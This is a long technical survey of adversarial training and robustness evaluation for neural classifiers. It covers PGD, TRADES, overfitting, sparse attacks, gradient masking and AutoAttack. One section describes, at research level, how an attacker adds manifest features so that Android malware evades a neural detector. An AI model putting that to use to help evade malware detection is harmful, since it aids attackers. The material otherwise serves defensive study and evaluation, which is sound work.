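On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.3, clean accuracy was 98.8% and accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts was 89.3%. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white makes a digit classifier similarly robust without adversarial training, so the 89.3% is less impressive than it looks. No equally simple trick is available for photographs.

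PGD training required larger networks than ordinary training did. Very small MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached lower losses on the adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues explain that a decision boundary that must stay outside a whole box around each image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images.

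This seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues' failure with iterative examples on ImageNet. Size may partly explain the difference, and the budget probably does too. Later ImageNet classifiers with real white-box robustness mostly used an epsilon of 2/255 or 4/255, whereas Kurakin and colleagues went up to 16/255. Robust accuracy drops a lot even between the two smaller budgets, from 43% at 2/255 to 30% at 4/255 for Wong and colleagues' classifiers.

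### TRADES

PGD training puts only altered images into the loss, so the developer has no direct way to say how much clean accuracy is worth. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from the fact that an image can count as a robust error for two reasons. Either the classifier gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but the decision boundary lies within epsilon. TRADES has one term for each:

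L(f(x), y) + β × the maximum over δ within the budget of D(f(x + δ), f(x)).

Here D measures how much the class probabilities differ between the two images. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the output, whether or not the output was correct. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient of D is zero, so a sign-based attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first step.

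Raising β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further increase gains less robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while going from 2 to 5 raises robust accuracy by less than 3 points and lowers clean accuracy by more than 3.

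A larger network trained with TRADES at β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 47.0% under the same kind of attack, so TRADES appeared to improve robust accuracy by nearly 10 points. A year later, researchers found that much of this gap came from differences in when the networks had stopped training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can appear to work for many epochs and then collapse. Within a short time, accuracy under PGD falls to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results, with an epsilon of 8/255, show how much depends on details:

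| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8, from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10, from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16, from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the collapse, since the collapsed networks have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table. The developer has to run PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stop when accuracy on the resulting examples drops. Wong and colleagues describe one-step training with a random start as just as effective as PGD training, but in their table it is 4.6 points behind.

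Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the examples more varied, because without it nearly every pixel moves by exactly epsilon and the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start makes the total change shorter on average, and that a single gradient is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of epsilon, about half the pixels change by the full epsilon and the rest by less, so the Euclidean length of the change is roughly 18% below that of FGSM. With a step of twice epsilon, every pixel changes by the full epsilon, so the total change is no shorter than FGSM's.

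Both accounts predict the collapse at a step of 16, so that row of the table doesn't distinguish between them. Modifying 10-step PGD training to test the variety explanation barely changed robust accuracy (50.6% compared with 50.5%), which counts against that explanation. The paper also found that a random start no longer prevents the collapse when epsilon is larger.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the key to fast adversarial training is recovering from collapse. Its experiment removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas ordinary one-step training with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 batches and never recovered. On this view, the random start mostly delays collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization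 for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports results consistent with this, with collapse around epoch 70 with a random start and around epoch 20 without one.

Other remedies start each attack from changes found in earlier epochs, add stronger noise without clipping the result, or penalise differences between the gradients at the clean and the altered image. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), none of the earlier methods adequately explains the collapse. A developer with enough compute to run several attack steps has good reason to do so.

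### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get worse, however long they train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained networks behave differently. Robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on adversarial training examples continues to fall. The table converts their l-infinity error rates to accuracies:

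| Dataset | Epsilon | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The easiest remedy is to keep the weights from when robust accuracy peaked. Choosing them by test accuracy would leak information about the test set, so Rice and colleagues chose them using 1,000 held-out training images. These weights had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the weights that scored highest on it.

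Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, plain PGD training stopped at its peak reached 57.7% accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Anyone comparing two training methods therefore needs to know how each paper chose its final weights.

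No other method in the study worked as well on its own as early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules, masking out part of each image (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup). The best of these reached 51.2% at the end of training. Larger networks peaked higher but still declined afterwards. The only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was more data. With 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the peak rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

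### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 architecture scored 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. On MNIST the drop is tiny, and Goodfellow and colleagues found an improvement. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network is overfitting a small dataset and hurts when it is underfitting a large one. Their own ImageNet network lost less than a point of accuracy, but it wasn't robust to iterative attacks, so the result doesn't show that a network can become robust with so small a loss.

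Some researchers think the loss of clean accuracy is inherent. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a toy problem in which training for robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give another, in which the line from 0 to 1 is cut into segments of length epsilon, labeled alternately negative and positive. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can move any point into the next segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is more robust, with an error of 50% on both clean and attacked inputs.

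In Zhang and colleagues' example, accuracy and robustness conflict because the perturbation budget, epsilon, is too large for the problem, so the example doesn't show that they must always conflict. When a point moves into the next segment, its true label changes too, so the perfect classifier's answer is still right and the altered point isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. If inputs from different classes always lay more than twice epsilon apart, a classifier could give every point within epsilon of an input that input's label, and it would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any loss of accuracy would then have to come from too little data, too small a network or an imperfect training method.

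*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) tries to reduce the loss of accuracy with extra data. An ordinary network first labels additional images, and the robust network then learns to match those labels on both clean and attacked versions. The TRADES measurements show a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy for only one method, one dataset and one network size, so they don't show whether a better method could avoid it.

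### What has changed since

These methods and their accuracies date from 2016 to 2020 and are not the current state of the art. The best methods of 2025 and 2026 still generate adversarial examples against the current network at each update. They differ from the earlier methods mainly in using much larger networks, pretrained weights, and extra training images from generative models.

Earlier experiments suggested the same. Rice and colleagues gained 6.5 points on top of early stopping by adding half a million images, while cutout, mixup and penalties on large weights added almost nothing. Generated images can serve the same purpose if a classifier labels them. They suit TRADES especially well, because its second term compares two outputs of the network and needs no label. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks help because adversarial training requires a more complicated boundary.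 Pretraining replaces the random initial weights, an option that Zhang and colleagues' algorithm already included.

These additions make it harder to tell whether a new training objective is any good. If a paper uses its own method to train a large network with generated images, then compares the results to those of TRADES from 2019, the data and the network may account for the whole difference. A fair comparison uses the same images, architecture, initial weights and stopping rule for both methods.

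## Training against changes to a few features

The training methods described so far mostly defend against small changes to every pixel of an image. Some data don't allow small changes. An Android app either requests access to the camera or it doesn't, so an attacker can't raise that feature by 0.03. But the attacker can switch a few features on or off, and can use JSMA to choose which ones.

### Features that are either on or off

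*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapts JSMA to Android malware. It uses DREBIN, a dataset of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. Each app is represented as a list of 545,333 ones and zeros, which record whether it has features such as a certain permission request, component or network address. The average malicious app has only 62 of these features.

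Their attack starts from a malicious app and tries to get it labelled harmless:

1. Compute the derivative of the "harmless" probability with respect to every feature.
2. Among the features that the app lacks and the attacker may add, find the one with the largest derivative. If none is positive, give up.
3. Set that feature to 1.
4. Repeat until the network labels the app harmless or the attacker has added 20 features.

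Because the attack uses probabilities, it has no need to search pairs.

Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, also use tables of separate features. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, cites a study that judged JSMA the most realistic attack on such detectors because it alters few features. *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021) reports that some researchers prefer JSMA for the same reason, while others prefer FGSM because JSMA takes so much computation. The two attacks can do similar damage. On NSL-KDD, a standard set of connection records, FGSM lowered one neural network's accuracy from 99.05% to 51.35%, and JSMA to 50.85%.

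### Which changes are valid

Unlike an altered image, which only has to look the same to a person, an altered malware file must still run and do its harmful work (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021, *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*).

Grosse and colleagues met this requirement by only adding features, since removing one could break the app. They also limited these additions to features that appear in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Adding one takes a single line and doesn't change the program's code. About 234,000 of the features qualify.

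These rules also keep the true label the same, because an app with the same malicious code is still malware.

The examples used in training should follow the same rules. Otherwise, the network would learn to resist changes that no attacker could make, and some examples labeled as malware might no longer do any harm.

For a linear detector, the worst valid change is easy to find. The attacker adds the 20 permitted features whose weights count most strongly towards "harmless". If no feature the attacker can add counted towards "harmless", this attack would never work, but the detector would lose any real evidence of harmlessness those features carry.

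Grosse and colleagues did nearly the opposite by training networks on manifest features alone, and the attack then succeeded on up to 99% of the malware. They attribute such failures to each remaining feature having more influence. In this case, the attacker could also add any feature the network used.

### Retraining on the altered malware

Grosse and colleagues chose a network with two hidden layers of 200 units for their defence experiments. They trained three versions, with different proportions of malware in each training batch. The attack success rate in the table is the share of correctly detected malware that the attack got past the network:

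| Malware in each batch | Clean accuracy | Malware missed without an attack | Attack success rate | Average features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.4% | 9.7% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 40% | 96.6% | 8.1% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
| 50% | 95.9% | 6.4% | 69.4% | 13.5 |

They then crafted adversarial examples against each trained network, mixed 20, 100 or 250 of them with harmless apps, and trained the network on this mix for one more epoch. They ran the attack again on the updated network.

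For the 30% network, 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 examples raised it to as much as 79%. The 40% network followed the same pattern. For the 50% network, 20 or 100 examples made almost no difference, and 250 reduced the rate from 69% to 68%.

These numbers don't support Grosse and colleagues' conclusion that retraining consistently reduces misclassification. Even the largest quoted gain is doubtful, because its baseline of 73% conflicts with the 63.1% they report elsewhere for the same architecture and proportion of malware. If 63.1% is the right baseline, retraining with 100 examples made the network more vulnerable.

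The experiment is also a poor test of adversarial training, because it used only examples crafted against the old network. Grosse and colleagues suggest crafting new ones after each round of training. Their attack would have been fast enough to run at every update, because it needs at most 20 gradient calculations per app.

The best proportion of adversarial examples is also unclear for intrusion detectors. In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), FGSM lowered a detector's accuracy from 99.61% to 14.13%, and I-FGSM lowered it to 8.85%. Adversarial training improved robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Raising the proportion of adversarial examples helped at only one of the training budgets tested, 0.7.

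### Faster attacks for the training loop

On images, JSMA is too slow to run at every weight update. Changing 20 colour values in each image of a batch of 128 from CIFAR-10 means scoring about 6 billion pairs of values. JSMA also never undoes a poorly chosen change, so its examples may be weak.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adapts PGD to change only a few pixels. The resulting attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step and then keeps only the largest changes, up to the pixel budget. It doesn't have to search over pairs of pixels, but it often gets stuck on a poor set of pixels. Zhong and Liu found that a network trained with PGD₀ was only 2.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 20 pixels.

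Sparse-PGD works better because it finds strong examples in few steps. Sparse-RS can be stronger with thousands of steps, but with only 20 it is nearly useless for training. For training, Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of Sparse-PGD and made it restart its choice of pixels less often. They also let it change more pixels than in testing, 120 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10.

With this attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 36.2% robust accuracy and TRADES reached 61.7%. Ordinary adversarial training did better on two sets of larger images:

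| Dataset | Pixels the attacker may change | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 200 | Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 200 | Sparse-PGD | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 600 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB | 600 | Sparse-PGD | 99.8% | 85.4% |

The gain in clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 could be due to chance, because the test used only 500 images. Still, neither dataset shows the large loss of clean accuracy that often comes with l-infinity training.

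### One-step training and loss smoothing

Twenty attack steps per update take a lot of computation, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried using one in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Their first attempt, with one step of Sparse-PGD, had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and TRADES with one step reached only 31.0%.

This is a form of catastrophic overfitting, but the usual explanation doesn't fit. In l-infinity training, the collapsed network often fails on smaller versions of the one-step change. To see whether that happened here, Zhong and colleagues tested a collapsed network on images with only part of each one-step change applied. Accuracy was 77.5% on clean images and 90.4% with the full change, and it never fell below 69% in between. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero by changing different pixels. The one-step attack had changed the wrong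 pixels, so adjusting the size of its changes could not help. Random starts, which often prevent the collapse in l-infinity training, did not prevent it here either.

Zhong and colleagues also argue that the loss is unusually bumpy in this kind of training. A small update to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one to change, and the training gradient then jumps. They derive a bound of this form on the jump:

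‖g₁ − g₂‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C.

Here g₁ and g₂ are the training gradients before and after the update, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights, δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes to the image, and A, B and C are constants.

The middle term can be much larger for sparse changes than for l-infinity changes. Two l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 differ by at most 16/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, so the Euclidean distance between them is at most 3.5. Two sparse changes to separate sets of 120 pixels can differ by 1 in each of 720 values, a distance of about 27.

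The paper proposes two remedies, and TRADES already does a version of both. The first replaces the usual label, which gives the true class a probability of 1, with a soft label that gives the other classes some probability too. Zhong and colleagues take these probabilities from a running average of the network's past predictions. The second mixes the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, which shrinks the last two terms of the bound.

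In the experiments, adding soft labels to plain one-step training raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while mixing in the clean loss raised it only to 2.6% and did not stop the collapse. In the theory, however, soft labels reduce a bound on how quickly the loss changes with the weights, not the bound on gradient jumps. Large gradient jumps may therefore contribute to the collapse, but they can't fully explain it.

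The best one-step method, Fast-LS-l₀, combines TRADES with these soft labels and adds random noise to the training images. The table compares it with 20-step methods on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 20 pixels:

| Method | Attack steps | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| TRADES, soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
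| Fast-LS-l₀ | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l₀ comes within 2.5 points of the best robust accuracy in less than a sixth of the training time. But its clean accuracy is about 7 points below that of plain 20-step TRADES, which is nearly as robust. A developer who has time for the longer training may prefer plain TRADES.

### Does protection carry over between I-FGSM and JSMA?

Training against I-FGSM or PGD gives little protection against a strong attack on a few pixels. Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained under different norms, along with networks trained on sparse attacks. In each case, the attacker could change 20 pixels:

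| Trained against | Networks | Accuracy under SparseFool | Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity changes | 4 | 49–55% | 5–7% |
| l2 changes | 4 | 55–64% | 5–14% |
| l1 changes | 2 | 61–65% | 17% |
| PGD₀ | 1 | 62.8% | 2.4% |
| Sparse-PGD | 1 | 81.2% | 36.2% |

A developer who tested only with SparseFool would conclude that l-infinity training protects about half the images and that the PGD₀ network is as robust as the l1 networks. Both conclusions would be badly wrong. Zhong and Liu did not include JSMA in this comparison, but JSMA usually has to change more pixels than SparseFool does, so testing with it could be just as misleading.

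A toy example shows why the protection doesn't transfer. Suppose one strong feature is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and each of 100 weak features is 0.2 in class A and −0.2 in class B. One attacker can change every feature by 0.3, as in I-FGSM, and another can set any one feature to any value between −1 and 1, as in JSMA.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the first attacker, who can lower that feature only from 1 to 0.7, but the second attacker fools it by changing the feature to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands the second attacker, who can lower its score only from 20 to 18.8, but the first attacker fools it by lowering the score to −10. Training against I-FGSM favours the classifier that uses the strong feature, and training against JSMA favours the one that uses the weak features.

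There is less evidence on whether few-feature training protects against I-FGSM, and most of it concerns l1 rather than l0 changes. *RAMP* (2024) starts with networks trained against l-infinity attacks and trains them further on l1 examples. Its method preserves more l-infinity robustness than plain l1 training does, which suggests that l1 training reduces that robustness.

Even among sparse attacks, training against one kind gives much less protection against another. The TRADES network trained against changes to scattered pixels kept 61.7% accuracy when the attacker changed 20 such pixels, but only 26.7% when the attacker changed a single 5 × 5 block. A network trained against block changes kept 55.9% under the same block attack.

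One direct test with JSMA looks much more encouraging. *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System* (2023) reports that an adversarially trained intrusion detector had an accuracy of 98.7% under FGSM, 98.47% under JSMA and 98.68% under PGD. The original detector's accuracy on clean data was 98.54%, so these three attacks apparently did almost no damage. These results would be unsurprising if the test examples were generated against the original detector rather than the retrained one. Carlini and Wagner's attack still reduced accuracy to 71.56%, so the high accuracy under JSMA does not show general robustness.

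JSMA can also fail against a detector that has had no adversarial training. In a test cited in the review of intrusion detection, JSMA never succeeded against a detector called Kitsune and FGSM succeeded 4% of the time, while other attacks did better.

### Training against several norms

The toy case also has a classifier that resists both attackers. It multiplies the strong feature by 17 and adds the weak ones, which gives a score of 37 for class A. The first attacker can lower this score to 1.9 and the second to 3, so the label never changes. But if the first attacker's budget rises from 0.3 to 0.4, no multiplier works, because resisting the first attacker takes a multiplier above 33 and resisting the second takes one below 20. Whether one network can resist both kinds of change may therefore depend on the budgets.

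The simplest way to train for several norms is to run one attack for each. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) describes two versions of this. One trains on the attack that causes the largest loss, and the other trains on the average loss over all the attacks. With two 10-step attacks, each update takes about 21 forward-backward passes, compared with 11 for a single attack.

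Multi steepest descent, the method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), combines several norms in one attack. At each step, it tries a move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Extreme norm adversarial training reduces the computation by fine-tuning a network that is already robust to attacks under one norm. RAMP also uses fine-tuning, but adds a loss term to help preserve the network's existing robustness.

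Weak tests are a concern here too. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied the trade-offs of defending against several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that they do not mention restarting their attacks, so restarts could lower their reported accuracies. The later paper also left out restarts when comparing the two methods, to keep the tests the same.

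*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* also mentions a method that trains only on l-infinity examples and gains some robustness to l0, l1 and l2 attacks by discarding inputs on which the network has low confidence. Labelling only the remaining inputs is easier than labelling all of them, so the method's results aren't comparable with the accuracies above.

Most multi-norm methods cover l1, l2 and l-infinity but leave out l0. Training against l1 attacks is a poor substitute, since l1-trained networks kept only 17% accuracy when the attacker could change 20 pixels. For malware or other data with on-off features, developers should also train against an attack that changes only a few features, under the same validity rules that a real attacker faces.

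## How to check that measured robustness to attack is real

When an attack fails on an image, testers usually can't tell whether there is no adversarial example within the budget or the attack missed one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy instead, but that bound is often far too low, especially if the developer didn't train the network for certification. Most testers therefore start with an upper bound and lower it by adding stronger and more varied attacks until the measured accuracy stops falling.

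### The order of the tests

The tester first fixes the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, which should normally include the weights. The tests then run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Measure clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can't be higher than this, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged.
2. Run the attack used in training, such as I-FGSM, with the same settings.
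3. Give that attack more steps and several random starts.
4. Run it with other losses, including targeted ones.
5. Run an attack that uses no gradients, such as a random search.
6. Craft examples on other networks and try them on this one. If the defence is an addition to an existing network, that network is a good place to start.
7. Design an attack for this particular defence, using everything known about how it works.

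Step 7 is an adaptive attack. If the developer changes the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack, because the old one targeted the previous design.

Steps 3 and 4 can lower the measured accuracy considerably. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 62.3% under FGSM, 53.9% under 20-step PGD and 51.8% under 100-step PGD. Even long PGD runs can overestimate robustness considerably. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a one-step method scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD at an epsilon of 8/255, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

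### How to combine several attacks

Suppose a tester has 1,000 test images. The model labels 900 correctly when they are clean, and it still labels 700 of those correctly after I-FGSM. The tester then runs a second attack on these 700, and the model labels 550 correctly.

Robust accuracy is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, because an attacker needs only one change that works and can use a different attack for each image. You don't need to run the second attack on the other 300 images, since the model has already failed on them.

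Suppose the tester had instead run the second attack separately on all 900 images. It would fool the same 150 I-FGSM survivors, plus 70 images that I-FGSM also fooled, leaving 680 correct. Accuracy would then be 70% under I-FGSM and 68% under the second attack. Reporting the lower figure would overstate robust accuracy by 13 percentage points, because the attacks fool largely different images.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend reporting the per-image worst case. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the model labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is

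the average over x of [ the minimum over a of s(a, x) ],

which can never be higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack.

Attack success rate, unlike robust accuracy, usually counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. I-FGSM succeeded on 200 of 900 such images (22.2%), and at least one of the two attacks succeeded on 350 (38.9%). The remaining 61.1% withstood both attacks. Multiplying this share by the clean accuracy of 90% gives the robust accuracy of 55%.

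A model can have low robust accuracy even when the attack success rate is low, because the success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 600 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 500 of those are still correct after the attack, the success rate is only 16.7%, but the robust accuracy is 50%.

The number of test images also affects how precise the measurement is. In a demonstration on Croce and colleagues' software page, a network labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first attack makes it mislabel 19 of those and the second makes it mislabel one more, which leaves 26 of the 50, or 52%. The same network scores 59.5% on the leaderboard, even though the attacks there are stronger, so the lower figure reflects the small sample. Even with 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 55% has a 95% margin of error of about three points either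 way.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. For example, a developer might round every pixel to one of ten levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. I-FGSM returns the original image, and the model appears robust. But a larger change within the allowed limit can still move pixels to a different level and change the label.

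One-step adversarial training can teach a network to mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design causes masking, which they call obfuscated gradients. They describe three causes and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
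- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the image or network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, using the expectation over transformation method that also helps against cameras.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that process the image through many repeated steps. The attacker can search only among images that this processing leaves unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

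Testers can look for masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative attack that has full access to the same model. (I-FGSM's weaker transfer to other models is not a sign of masking.)
- A black-box attack beats white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
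- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.

The last sign is especially easy to check. With an epsilon of 1 on a 0 to 1 scale, the attacker can replace any image with any other, including one the model assigns to a different class. Unless the model gives every possible image the same label, any accuracy above zero means the attack is failing.

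A model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

### Nine published defences, tested again

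Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using new attacks that stayed within the limits set in each original paper, the team broke six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy in the new test |
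|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | l2, 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | l-infinity, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | l2, 0.005 | 55% |
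| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.015 | 15% |

The l2 budgets are normalised for image size, so they aren't comparable with those elsewhere. Only the last two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Both are forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed figure, though the figure claimed for cascade training was modest.

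Several defenses were originally tested without an obvious attack. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was tested only against a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step of an iterative attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Random resizing and padding was not tested against an attack over many random choices because its developers considered this computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

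Masking can also make adversarial training less effective, as it did with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. In their tests, examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which is one of the five signs of masking. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower it to 30%, below the 47% for PGD training without the encoding. The model had gained little robustness to strong attacks because the attack used in its training was weak.

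### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and a developer has little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
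2. Auto-PGD with a targeted loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. A targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice epsilon. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. At each check, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. This helps with loops like the one in the two-feature example, where I-FGSM alternated between two points forever. Only every other step in that loop raises the loss, so Auto-PGD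 would halve the step size.

The DLR loss deals with another way in which gradients can disappear. For an image with true class y, it equals

−(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the first belongs to the true class, the DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the predicted label or the DLR loss, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Defensive distillation causes the same problem for JSMA.

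Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model on which almost every derivative was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. This supports the rounding explanation for some failures of untargeted I-FGSM, but it doesn't prove that rounding caused the failures in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

Croce and Hein also compared attacks on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of a quarter of epsilon:

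| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Difference between logits | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered the average by four to five points, while replacing fixed-step PGD lowered it by only one or two. A tester with limited time should therefore try another loss before trying a more sophisticated search. The plain difference between logits did almost as well as DLR on average, but was up to 21 points worse on individual models.

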